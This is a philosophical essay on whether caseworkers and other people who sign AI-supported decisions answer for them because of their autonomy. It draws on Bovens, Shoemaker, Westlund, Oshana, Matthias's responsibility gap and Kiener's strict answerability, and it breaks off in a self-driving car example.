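# Human autonomy as a basis for accountability in AI-supported decisions

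## Autonomy, answerability and AI decision support

AI decision support is the use of an AI system's output to inform a decision that formally remains a person's own. The decision-maker is the person who takes or signs the decision, and the affected person is the one who bears its effects. Benefit offices, hospitals, lenders, insurers and armed forces all use it, usually with the assurance that a person stays in charge and will answer for the result. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the basis for that assurance. One view is that people answer for their decisions because they made them autonomously, by their own judgement and values, so a system that weakens their autonomy also weakens the basis for holding them to account. The opposing view is that the duty to answer comes first, as part of a job or activity, and is the reason to protect the autonomy of whoever has that duty.

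AI systems commonly support human decisions in ordinary administration. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian federal government's register of its AI systems, found that about 86.3% of them serve government employees and only a small share are aimed at the public. The register's entries describe trained staff as interpreting the output, acting on it and keeping the authority to decide, but the entries can't show how closely staff read the output before signing. One tool, ProteBee, has the stated aim of cutting analysis time by at least half. Whether that helps or harms the analyst's judgement depends on which parts of the analysis are cut.

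Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office has forty files to get through in a day. For one claim, a system gives a fraud-risk score of 81 out of 100 and recommends suspending payment. She checks the score, looks briefly at the file, sees nothing wrong and approves the suspension. The claimant falls two months behind on rent and appeals, and the tribunal writes to the caseworker because her name is on the letter. Why should she have to answer for the decision? She did not build the system, choose it or set the threshold, and she may have no idea what went into the score. But she did sign the decision, and formally she could have refused.

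### Autonomy over a life and within a job

People are autonomous when they govern their decisions by their own judgement and values. This takes competence, the ability to understand, weigh and check what bears on the decision. It also takes authenticity, which means acting on values that are one's own and were not imposed unnoticed. The caseworker's competence suffers if she can't find out why the score is 81. Her authenticity is harder to assess. Suppose she took the job believing that a family short of rent should get the benefit of the doubt, but two years of working through a queue sorted by suspected fraud have made her suspicious of everyone in it, without her ever deciding to change her mind. Some philosophers would ask whether she would endorse the new attitude on reflection, knowing how she came by it. Others think that certain values cannot be autonomous, even if a person endorses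 them after much reflection.

In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) give a longer list of autonomy's components: a person's capacities for self-determination, the duties those capacities place on others, respect from others, self-respect, and the exercise of the capacities. Money, law, culture and information are outside conditions. (Views that make autonomy depend on a person's relations to others are called relational autonomy.) For the caseworker, the most important distinction is between having a capacity and using it. On this account, she is fit to bear full responsibility for what she does because she is an adult with ordinary powers of judgement. But if she defers to the score instead of forming her own view, she exhibits what they call cognitive heteronomy, in which a person willingly lets someone or something else do the judging.

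Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that handing a task to a system can be an autonomous act, provided that the person does it deliberately, without coercion or manipulation, and gains room for other things that matter to her. An employee may never get that choice, because her office bought the system, and the time it saves may go into more files rather than into things that matter to her.

A person can have autonomy in her life as a whole but lack it within one field of skill, or the reverse. The caseworker may live exactly as she pleases and have no independent judgement left about fraud, while someone whose family dictates where she lives may still read X-rays with great skill and independence. Much philosophical writing on autonomy concerns whole lives, including what to believe, whom to live with and what work to do. Interference then matters more or less according to what it affects. Laitinen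 and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom hindering someone's religion is a grave matter and making them stop at a red light hardly counts. By that measure, a risk score on an office screen looks much like the red light. But a tribunal reviewing a suspended claim is concerned with the caseworker's autonomy within her field, which designers of these systems can also aim to protect.

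### Accountability and answerability

People use the word "accountability" too loosely in public debate. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that it has become a dustbin for good intentions, and he proposes a narrow definition. An actor is accountable to a forum when the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these conditions must hold. An office that publishes its scoring formula has been transparent, but nobody is accountable for the formula unless a particular forum can question someone about it. Consequences must also be possible, even if no forum ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

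For the caseworker, the forum might be the tribunal, her supervisor, a court or the national audit office. It need not be her employer or anyone else who gave her the power to decide. The actor might also be the office as a whole, since Bovens allows organisations to be actors. His definition does not require the actor to have acted freely. If the rules oblige the caseworker to explain the suspension to the tribunal, and the tribunal can question and judge her, she is accountable to it under his definition even if she never opened the file.

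Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, reviewed competing definitions of accountability and found answerability, the need to give an account, at the core of all of them. They recommend establishing in each case who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and how. The answer to "why" shapes the other answers. A forum may want to compensate the claimant, punish a culprit, reassure the public or give officials a motive to take more care. A person's autonomy could matter a great deal for punishment and much less for compensation.

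A forum can summon nearly anyone the rules allow, but a person is answerable in the philosopher's sense only if it is fitting to ask for her reasons. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of moral responsibility has to distinguish three conceptions, which he developed in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. On his account, attributability concerns character, and people respond to it with admiration or disdain. If the caseworker enjoys cutting people off, that cruelty is attributable to her. Answerability concerns the quality of someone's judgement and goes with pride and regret. Accountability, in Shoemaker's usage, concerns regard for others and goes with anger and gratitude, so a claimant who finds out that the caseworker never thought about him has reason to be angry. Bovens uses the word for a relation between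 actor and forum, in which an official can owe an auditor an explanation without anyone being angry with her. "Accountability" without qualification will refer to Bovens's relation.

Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that an answerable agent must be able to answer the question "Why did you F instead of not-F?" To do so, she needs access to the reasons for not-F and the ability to see them as reasons. Shoemaker uses this to show that someone may be open to one form of responsibility and closed to another. Psychopaths, for example, can be cruel, and so earn disdain, while being largely unable to treat other people's interests as reasons. The caseworker has no such deficit, but if the system left the claimant's payslips out of the file, she had nothing to weigh against the score and can say little about why she suspended the benefit instead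 of paying it. Shoemaker has lasting deficits in mind, so applying his test to information missing from a single decision goes beyond his cases. The extension seems fair, though, since in both situations the person cannot compare the reasons for and against.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if she meets two conditions. She must have been able to affect what happened (the control condition), and she must have known, or been able to know, what mattered (the epistemic condition).

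A natural reading of control is that the person could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged that reading in 1969 with a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* retells. Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to perform. Black will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of refusing, but Jones goes ahead for his own reasons and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply with a dilemma about how Black can tell what Jones will do. If Jones's choice was causally fixed beforehand, those who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible, and if it wasn't fixed, he may have had an alternative.

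John Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew the idea of guidance control from such cases. On their view, the process that led to the action must have been the person's own and responsive to reasons, meaning that different reasons would have led it elsewhere in an intelligible pattern. If the benefits software would have overridden any refusal, a caseworker who reads the file, finds fraud and signs has still guided her own decision. If she could have refused but suspends every claim scoring above 80 whatever the file contains, she had an alternative, but her signature responded only to the score. One could defend her by describing the process more generously, as reliance on a tool that she has grounds to trust and would stop relying on if she heard it was misfiring. That argument depends on whether she could find out about the misfiring.

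The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes four things a blameworthy person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. The caseworker knows that she is suspending a payment and probably knows that someone may lose their home as a result, but she may not know that this claimant has done nothing wrong.

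Ignorance excuses people, except when the ignorance is itself their fault. Holly Smith, a moral philosopher, called an act that brings about such ignorance a benighting act. Skipping the training day on how the score works would be one. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the same conditions for blame apply to the benighting act, so someone who skipped the training is to blame only if she was fully aware that she was doing wrong and might end up ignorant of something important. Few people do that, so on this view far fewer people are blameworthy than is commonly thought. Opponents think this standard is far too strict, because a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though she didn't think of the allergy. Many of them require only that the person had the relevant knowledge, even if she wasn't thinking of it, or that she could reasonably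 have foreseen the outcome.

The dispute matters more than usual with decision support, because the benighting act, the one that caused the caseworker's ignorance, is often someone else's. A supplier may have withheld the error rates, for example, or a manager may have cancelled the training.

### What a system changes on the desk

A system can alter the material of a decision in at least five ways, which often occur together.

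- Selecting: of the forty documents in a claim, eight appear on the caseworker's screen.
- Ranking: the claims with the highest suspected fraud come first, and she reaches the others tired.
- Scoring: the number 81 stands beside the claimant's name before she has read anything.
- Summarising: six pages of medical letters become one paragraph, which leaves out last week's operation.
- Removing options: the form offers "suspend" and "pay", and the old button for requesting another document has gone.

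A careful person can undo some of these more easily than others. She can check a score against the file and, if she has time, read the letters behind a summary. She can correct a selection only if she first suspects that something is missing, and she cannot restore the button however careful she is. This fits with Laitinen and Sahlgren's view that a recommendation clearly presented as one leaves thought intact, that hidden influence is more of a threat to autonomy, and that coercion consists in taking away meaningful options or offering ones that nobody can refuse.

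None of the five is bad in itself. Human assistants also select and summarise, nobody can read everything, and a good summary may leave the caseworker more competent than forty raw documents would. But people rely on such help more than they should. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system misses. A caseworker with this bias might have the payslips open and still suspend the claim. She had the evidence, and she had control in the sense that she could refuse, but she failed to use them, so it is hard to say whether the system took her judgement away or she gave it up.

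### The grounding claim and its reverse

The case for protecting autonomy as a basis for accountability runs as follows.

1. People answer for a decision only if it expresses their own judgement.
2. A decision expresses their own judgement only if they made it autonomously.
3. Decision support can leave the signature in place and take the autonomy away.
4. So answerability requires preserving autonomy.

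The first two steps depend on the grounding claim that people answer for a decision because, and only so far as, they made it autonomously. Much of this claim's appeal comes from fairness. The philosopher Gary Watson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under moral responsibility, pointed out that holding people to account raises a question of fairness that merely crediting an action to them does not, because it involves making demands on them and treating them adversely when they fall short. Punishing the caseworker for an error she had no way of seeing, for example, looks unfair.

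The second step is the most open to attack. Attributionist philosophers such as Angela Smith hold that people are responsible for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, including things they did not control. Smith's (2012) *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* defended a unified account of responsibility against Shoemaker's three-part one. An attributionist could say that the caseworker's quick approval expresses her judgement that this file did not deserve ten minutes, and that the judgement is hers even if it is a poor one and she never exercised her autonomy in any fuller sense. This reply works well for laziness but much less well for a caseworker whose system left out the payslips, because her approval reveals very little about what she values.

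The argument also lacks a premise it needs to reach its conclusion. If the first three steps are true, a caseworker without autonomy does not answer for the decision. One could accept that and keep the system as it is, leaving the claimant with nobody to ask. To conclude that the office should preserve the caseworker's autonomy, one must also assume that somebody in her position ought to be able to answer for the decision. That premise can't be based on her autonomy, since it is needed to explain why the office should give her any.

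The reverse claim starts from the duty to answer. That duty exists because the office exercises power over people who are entitled to an explanation, and the caseworker took it on with the post. Since she must answer, she needs the time, information and authority to answer well, that is, autonomy in this part of her work. The idea that answering comes first has some support. Williams and colleagues quote an English judge, Stephen Sedley, who observed in 1994 that giving reasons may concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions. If so, the duty to give reasons helps to produce the judgement that the decision-maker must later explain. Manuel Vargas's theory of responsibility similarly justifies the whole practice of praising and blaming people partly by the capacities it cultivates in them.

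The danger in the reverse claim is that it makes duties too easy to assign. An office could write into every job description that the signatory answers for the outcome, change nothing about what caseworkers see on screen, and then present a caseworker whenever a tribunal wants an answer. The extreme case is strict answerability, where people must answer for harm that they caused and had a duty to guard against, even if they were not at fault. A defender has to explain why this differs from appointing a scapegoat, presumably by insisting that the duty also binds the office to equip the caseworker. Under the grounding claim, a caseworker who could neither refuse nor know better is the wrong person to ask for an answer. The reverse claim holds that she is the right person, but that she has a serious complaint of her own against the people who left her unable to give one.

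Real cases can separate the two claims if we ask the same four questions about each case. What did the system show, hide or remove? Could the decision-maker have decided otherwise, and what would she have risked by doing so? Could she tell that the system was wrong from the information she had at the time? Who had to answer for the decision in the end? The first three questions bear on whether she was autonomous. If refusing would have lost her the job, for example, she was free to refuse only in a limited sense. The fourth question is about what an institution did, and institutions often make the wrong people answer, so we also need an argument about whether the institution was right. The most informative cases are those in which the decision-maker lacked autonomy but still seems to have a duty to answer.

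## The deferential person and autonomy as readiness to answer

The deferential person is a common example in the philosophy of autonomy. Thomas Hill described one, the Deferential Wife, in his essay *Servility and Self-Respect*, and Andrea Westlund developed a theory of autonomy partly in response to such cases. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (Lee, 2022) retells Westlund's version. The wife defers to her husband's preferences, and when his job requires a move that will disrupt her own life, she agrees to it. When a friend asks why, she struggles to answer and finally says that she just wants him to have what he wants. The case raises the question of whether she is autonomous if nobody has threatened or deceived her, and she has thought about the arrangement and approves of it.

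Her husband hides nothing from her, and she could say no, though that might start a quarrel. But she can't tell when he is wrong, because she judges every plan by whether he wants it. When the friend asks her to answer for the move, she more or less passes the question on to him. She is a clearer test case than the caseworker with the missing payslips because she has both information and options. If she lacks autonomy, the cause must lie in how she relates to her own decisions.

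### Why approving of one's motives may not be enough

The deferential wife is autonomous according to one well-known family of views. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin held, in somewhat different ways, that people govern themselves when they act on desires that they approve of at a higher level. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes she didn't, so the craving moves her against her will. Someone who wants to visit her mother, and is glad that she wants to, acts on a desire of her own. Dworkin added that the reflection must itself be free of manipulation. The wife meets both conditions, because she approves of wanting what her husband wants and nobody has tampered with her reflection. Asking whether her motives are coherent doesn't help either, because, as *The Abnegated Self* points out, a person's desires and reasons could fit together perfectly and still all derive from somebody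 else.

Michael Bratman gave a further reason for crediting such approval to the person. He argued that long-standing policies tie a life together over time, so they can represent the person's own point of view. Westlund's *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) disputed this, and Stoljar's *Autonomy or Authenticity?* (2011) sets out the argument. Someone might adopt an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. The policy organises her weeks, but a friend may well feel that it comes from the depression and not from her. A friend of the deferential wife may likewise feel that her deference comes from her husband. A policy can grip a person much as a craving grips an addict, and higher-level approval of the policy can't rule this out, because that approval may grip her too.

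### Readiness to answer

For Westlund, a person shows that a policy is her own by being disposed to hold herself answerable to outside critical perspectives for the commitments that guide her actions. When someone gives her a reason against what she is doing, she treats it as one she has to deal with. The critic may be imaginary, so she can have this disposition even when nobody around her is asking questions. Westlund doesn't require every desire to survive a real examination, which would be far too much to ask. Nor is it enough that a desire would survive an idealised examination, since a person who never reflects on anything could meet that standard.

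The deferential wife lacks this readiness to answer. When challenged, she can only repeat her husband's point of view and never adds one of her own. Westlund calls this deep deference and contrasts it with an extreme Anti-Feminist, who also thinks that wives should let their husbands make all the decisions. The Anti-Feminist has a justification ready, perhaps from the creed of her religious community, and will argue about it with anyone. Westlund counts her as autonomous even if her arguments are poor and she loses the debate. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, describes the required attitude as a kind of humility, an openness to finding out that one cannot defend a commitment after all.

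Lee raises the possibility that the Anti-Feminist defers out of obedience to the Bible, in which case she may be as deeply deferential as the wife and only more articulate. For Westlund, the Anti-Feminist differs from the wife because she is willing to keep evaluating herself in an open-ended exchange. A stock answer would then not be enough if she refused to hear questions about it.

The account may also favour people who like to argue. The philosopher Ingra Schellenberg drew on her work as a clinical ethicist to describe Betty, a patient who refused a skin graft that might have saved her life and who seemed to find the demand for reasons unreasonable. Westlund thinks Betty was in the grip of her independence and her opposition to authority. But Westlund also limits who may demand an answer and in what form. The critic must have a clear stake in the matter, one the critic can expect the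 other person to care about. That person can respond by going away to reflect or by ending a relationship. Lee still worries about people who feel threatened by such exchanges. The worry is smaller when the decision concerns someone else's rent, because the claimant plainly has the standing to ask for an answer.

Westlund's view of autonomy is relational, a label that Lee treats as an umbrella term. Some relational views concern a person's position in society. Others require particular values, or at least the ability to reject oppressive norms, and presumably wouldn't count the Anti-Feminist as autonomous. Westlund requires no particular values, but she makes a relation to possible critics part of what autonomy is. In *Ghost-written lives*, Garnett (2023) offers a rival explanation of the deferential person, in which deference undermines autonomy because it is a relation where one person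 rules another. This explanation is harder to apply to someone who defers to software, because a risk score has no will with which to rule anybody, though the managers who set its threshold do. Westlund's explanation applies more easily, because it concerns how a person responds to a challenge and doesn't depend on what she defers to.

Paul Benson's version puts authority first. Benson (2005), in *Taking Ownership*, asks how an action can belong to someone in a fuller sense than being intentional. According to Pisani (2024), in *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*, Benson answers that people own their actions by claiming the authority to speak for those actions in the face of potential criticism. They need not do this out loud. A person can authorise a partner to act for them simply by treating the partner as having that authority, and can authorise themselves in the same way.

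But a person can claim this authority only if she regards herself as having it. In *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (2011), Benson argues that people may lose autonomy because they don't think themselves competent to answer, or worthy of being the one who answers. Westlund largely agrees about severe self-doubt, but she thinks that too much confidence also threatens autonomy, since people who are certain they are right have stopped listening. Both failures could occur in the benefits office. For example, a junior caseworker whose managers keep telling her that the model is more likely to be right may never come to see herself as someone with a view to defend.

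### Is readiness to answer really autonomy?

Christman (2011), in *Comments on Westlund and Mackenzie and Poltera*, accepts that readiness to answer matters but classifies it as a competence. He says the deferential person might return to her original values after being questioned, and those values would have been hers all along, but she lacks the ability to examine the reasons for them. He also doubts that this ability has much to do with other people. If the purpose of answering is to check that one's commitments are well founded, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well.

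Westlund replies that a deeply deferential person may be quite capable of examining objections and constructing arguments, but doesn't hold herself to any expectation of doing so. If readiness to answer is a competence, it is a normative one, which includes a sense of owing a response to people who legitimately ask for it. The reply seems right to distinguish having a skill from feeling bound to use it. Westlund's point also limits what Christman's machine could do, because a program that makes the caseworker type a reason before she suspends a claim might test her thinking without being someone to whom she owes the reason. But the reply is open to Benson's earlier objection that holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about such standards. Westlund says she is still grappling with this.

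Stoljar first worried about dispositions that never show. Someone who lives under an oppressive ideology may never meet a serious challenge, and a girl who gets no schooling may never develop the disposition at all. Westlund accepts that an unchallenged person can still be autonomous. She points out that most of us hold values nobody has ever questioned, and that it matters whether we would be open to rethinking them. She concedes more on authenticity. Westlund had imagined two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, only one of whom is prepared to respond to critics. Stoljar objected that both women see their faith as essential to who they are, so it isn't plausible that the unresponsive one is less authentic. Westlund now agrees that a person can have autonomy or authenticity without the other.

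Stoljar later went further in her chapter *Answerability*, written for Hutchison, Mackenzie and Oshana's *Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility* (2018). She argued that answerability may be sufficient for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. The chapter responds to a problem that the philosopher Serene Khader named the agency dilemma. If we say that people in very constrained circumstances lack autonomy, we seem to erase them as agents and dismiss their values, but if we say that they have it, we seem to overlook what the circumstances did to them. Stoljar denies their autonomy but grants that they have a perspective of their own and may be responsible for what they do. Westlund can partly agree, because she thinks that oppression often destroys readiness to answer and therefore autonomy too. Her account is less helpful for a person who keeps the readiness but loses the options.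 For example, a caseworker's willingness to defend her suspensions to anyone does not restore a button that the software has removed.

Pisani thinks that both Westlund and Benson make autonomy too reactive. People often act without anyone ever criticising them, and he doesn't think a mere ability to respond makes those actions their own. He would also count plain statements of one's view towards autonomy, including those that nobody has challenged. Westlund's defence of unchallenged values is a fair reply to at least part of this. Pisani's complaint about timing is harder to answer. On Benson's account, a person who gave in to pressure from a religious leader could make the action autonomous later by defending it. Benson acknowledges this and doesn't find it troubling. A caseworker might sign a suspension without reading it, then construct a good case for it when the tribunal writes. She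 would have taken responsibility for the decision, but it would be odd to say that she governed it.

Pisani also notes that someone can have all the openness Westlund asks for and still give in to pressure on a particular occasion. This matters for any institution that wants to use readiness to answer as evidence, because a tribunal usually reviews a single decision rather than the caseworker's general character.

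### Responsible without being autonomous

According to the grounding claim, people answer for decisions only to the extent that they made them autonomously. If so, the deferential wife's lack of autonomy should excuse her from answering for her decisions. Marina Oshana (2002) and Nomy Arpaly (2002) deny that responsibility depends on autonomy in this way. *Autonomy and Responsibility* (Radoilska, 2022) explains their arguments.

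Oshana distinguishes the rationality needed for autonomy from the rationality needed for responsibility. Autonomy, for her, means directing and managing one's own life over time, which requires the instrumental rationality to form consistent plans, find the means to carry them out and revise them when necessary. Responsibility requires an understanding of moral considerations as reasons that have authority. A person can have either without the other. The submissive person doesn't run his own life, but he remains "a competent subject of moral address" unless his own psychology or the people he follows have incapacitated him. If the wife's husband asked her to help him cheat his sister out of an inheritance, she could understand what was wrong with it. People could fittingly ask her why she helped, and "he wanted me to" would be a bad answer because she was capable of giving a better one.

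Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is his duty to turn in his friend Jim but finds he can't do it. Huck acts against his best judgement, so he is not in control of himself. Arpaly nevertheless thinks he deserves praise, because he is responding to good moral reasons without recognising them as such. She advises against asking whether someone was autonomous when the real question is whether they were morally responsible, since the word "autonomous" has too many irrelevant associations.

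The objection that Oshana has only changed the subject from single decisions to whole lives is partly right, since a submissive husband may still choose autonomously whether to lie to a neighbour. But Westlund's account concerns particular choices, and it creates a worse problem for the grounding claim. If autonomy is readiness to answer, and people must answer only so far as they are autonomous, then someone could reduce or escape her duty to answer by ignoring her critics. Westlund does not draw this conclusion, since she is explaining autonomy and not exempting anyone. Her theory fits the reverse claim better. She describes the autonomous person as sensitive to what others can legitimately demand, so her theory requires some demands to be legitimate whether or not the person is sensitive to them.

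### Three pairings of autonomy with responsibility

Radoilska resists separating autonomy from responsibility completely. She thinks that each of three conceptions of autonomy pairs naturally with one of the three kinds of responsibility that Shoemaker distinguishes, and that the link differs from pair to pair. The meaning of the grounding claim therefore depends on which pair is under discussion.

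She pairs self-governance with accountability in Shoemaker's sense. Both depend on what she calls core agency, the active part that people play in their own conduct. On Ben Colburn's theory, voluntary choice with acceptable alternatives available gives people both their autonomy and their responsibility for the consequences, which makes the grounding claim close to true by definition. The deferential wife then has to answer, assuming that staying put was an acceptable alternative. But other accounts of accountability don't require a choice. In Angela Smith's example, someone forgets a friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, yet the friend can reasonably complain if the lapse shows how little her feelings matter to the person who forgot.

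Autonomy can even remove the need to answer for a choice. Radoilska cites *Re MB*, a 1997 English ruling that a competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". This protection applies to choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, so it does not extend to a caseworker deciding about somebody else's income. The patient and the caseworker may be equally autonomous, but only the caseworker owes anyone an explanation, so autonomy alone cannot create a duty to answer.

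Radoilska pairs authenticity with attributability, which concerns what an action reveals about someone's deeper self. On this version of the grounding claim, people answer for a decision because it shows who they are. The wife's deference surely shows who she is, if it is central to her idea of herself. Even actions that conflict with a person's self-image can be attributable to them. Jada Strabbing argues that a weak-willed choice is attributable to the person because she valued what she gave in to, though less than the alternative she passed up. The authenticity version of the claim is hard to apply when a system hides half the file. An approval based on the visible half may show that the caseworker is careless or trusting, or it may show little about them.

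Relational autonomy goes with answerability, and what matters here is whether people meet as equals. Jeanette Kennett and Jessica Wolfendale describe people who lack "moral security" because poverty or discrimination has cut the connection between their efforts and the results. Such people have little reason to plan far ahead, and others then blame them for poor self-control and treat it as the cause of their troubles. If the grounding claim means that people are answerable to the extent that they have equal standing, it protects them from some of this blame, but it may also exclude them from the conversation. Radoilska prefers to keep asking them for answers and to have each side question the other, so that people who demand an answer must also account for whom they question and why.

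### Two caseworkers who accept every score

None of these philosophers discusses decision support in the works described here, so the following example applies their ideas to it. Ruth and Maya work in the same benefits office and approve every suspension that the system recommends. They see the same screen, which in one case leaves out the claimant's payslips. Either could refuse, but she would have to explain why to her manager. Neither has any sign that the score in that case is wrong. The claimants appeal, and a tribunal asks both caseworkers for an explanation.

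Ruth says the system gave a score of 81. When the tribunal asks why she relied on it, she says the system is there to give scores. An article for managers, *Own your words to gain authority*, describes a similar habit in people who keep saying "The CEO needs this". Some of them have too little autonomy to say anything else, while others have become used to speaking as mouthpieces. Ruth could be in either position, and her office would need to know which before trying to address the problem.

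Maya gives a different answer. She says her office compared the system's recommendations with the results of past appeals and found that the system made fewer mistakes than caseworkers did on their own. She would stop relying on it if appeals overturned more than one suspension in ten, or if it kept making mistakes about people with irregular earnings. (The numbers are invented.) She defers just as often as Ruth, but in Westlund's terms her deference isn't deep, because a critic could tell her something that would change what she does.

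The tribunal should still be careful with Maya. If the supplier handed out her speech at a training day and she has never thought about it since, she is only reciting it, and Lee's doubt about the Anti-Feminist applies to her too. The tribunal would learn more by giving her evidence against the system and seeing how she responds. Her conditions are also of little use if she never hears the results of appeals, and she may lack the power to act on them. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that authority over one's choices depends in part on recognition by others, so if the office treated each of Maya's refusals as a data-entry mistake, her autonomy would suffer however good her reasons were.

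Even if Maya is sincere, she can defend only the policy of following the system. The claimant wants to know why she stopped his money, and she can tell him nothing that she wouldn't tell everyone with a score above 80. Whether defending the policy is enough probably depends on what is at stake and how easily she could have looked for the payslips.

Ruth must answer to her claimant just as Maya must answer to hers, so a grounding claim that uses Westlund's idea of autonomy can't be right, because it requires an answer only from Maya. Ruth understands as well as Maya does that wrongly suspending a benefit can make someone lose their home, so on Oshana's view her claimant can still fittingly ask her to answer. He has the same complaint as Maya's claimant but gets a worse explanation. We should want Ruth to become more like Maya because he is owed a better one. The office owes him something too,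 particularly if it trained Ruth to accept scores without ever giving her a reason to trust them. A tribunal that questions only Ruth will not find out how the office trained her.

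## The lorry driver, the lawyer and answering without control

Ruth could at least have asked what lay behind the score. The reverse claim faces a harder test when someone had no control over what went wrong and no means of foreseeing it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would put more and more people in that position, so that often nobody would be responsible for what the machines did.

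His argument starts from the control and epistemic conditions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes how the machine will behave in normal use. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

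No manual can describe in advance what a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn from the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lifts a bad command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the software had adjusted itself to the building, and learning by trial and error is bound to produce some errors. If the software is a neural network, its designers can test how it behaves but can't directly read what it has stored. Matthias concludes that nobody controls such a machine enough to be fairly held responsible for it. Society must either do without these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

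Much AI decision support may fall outside this argument. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, and says in a footnote that the trivial solution would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this only because the program is meant for places without such an expert. The benefits office has someone to check the output, so the responsibility gap arises there only if she can't really supervise the system. According to Matthias, supervision is impossible when a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast for a person to control.

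Matthias also gives "responsible" two meanings. It can describe someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone who rightly attracts reactions such as resentment and praise. He requires control for both. Resenting a person who had no control would clearly be unfair, but it is less obvious that asking her for an explanation would be.

### A driver who did nothing wrong

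The English philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams was interested in what he called agent-regret, the particular sorrow of someone who wishes that his own actions had not contributed to a tragedy. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the case to ask about responsibility instead. He stipulates that the driver was not negligent and neither intended nor could have foreseen the accident. Kiener thinks the driver is answerable for it all the same, because he satisfies two clauses that are together sufficient for being answerable for a harm:

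1. The person caused the harm.
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The driver caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people. He satisfies the second clause even though he fully met that obligation. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from the law, where it means no fault is required.

The child's parents may therefore ask the driver to answer, and he must. He should explain what happened from his side, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. His answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Even if the parents already know all this, Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear it from him.

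Kiener's argument builds on the work of the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. Kiener adds that people who think of themselves as moral and rational agents can't simply dismiss a reason that applied to them.

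He then extends this from reasons in general to obligations to guard against harm. The driver took every reasonable precaution, so in one sense he met his obligation. But the precautions were meant to keep pedestrians alive, and a child died. Kiener looks for the next best thing the driver can do, and starts by ruling out calling the death bad luck and saying that it has nothing to do with him. Other philosophers have called such a response callous and appalling. It would also inflict what Kiener calls expressive harm, the further harm people do when they fail to respond properly after causing harm. By answering to the parents, the driver avoids this and treats them as people who can make claims on him. Kiener concludes that answering is at least part of the next best thing.

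Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument. The extension from Gardner is its weakest part. Gardner was writing about reasons that people fail to conform to, whereas the driver fully met his duty to take care. The purpose of that duty went unmet, but a critic could deny that this leaves the driver with anything more to do. The callousness of walking away is better evidence, but it has other possible explanations. The philosopher David Enoch thinks that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can and should take responsibility by an act of will. On both views, it is wrong for the driver to walk away. On Kiener's view, though, the parents are entitled to an answer before the driver has decided anything, which seems closer to how most people would see their position.

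Strict answerability resembles strict liability in law because neither depends on intention, recklessness or negligence. But strict liability mainly concerns conviction, punishment and compensation, and evidence that the defendant took care makes no difference to it. Strict answerability concerns an obligation to explain or justify oneself. Answering gives the driver the opportunity to avoid blame by showing that he took care.

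Shoemaker, who ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgement, reaches the opposite conclusion. As Kiener reports his view, a harm reflects someone's judgement if she still endorses her reason for acting after seeing the result, or if it makes sense for her to reconsider and change how she decided. The driver never had a reason for hitting a child, and he has nothing to change because he drove well. Shoemaker therefore denies that he is answerable. But after a real accident, nobody knows at first whether the driver did anything wrong, and people usually find out by asking him. An institution that questioned only those whose judgement was already known to be at fault would have to establish fault before it could question anyone.

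### Too many people to ask

When Kiener applies his two clauses to AI, he finds far more answerable people than he needs. In one example, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up on a clear road, and Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions, and the car accelerates, loses its grip and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. So are any testers, interface designers, regulators and executives whose work contributed.

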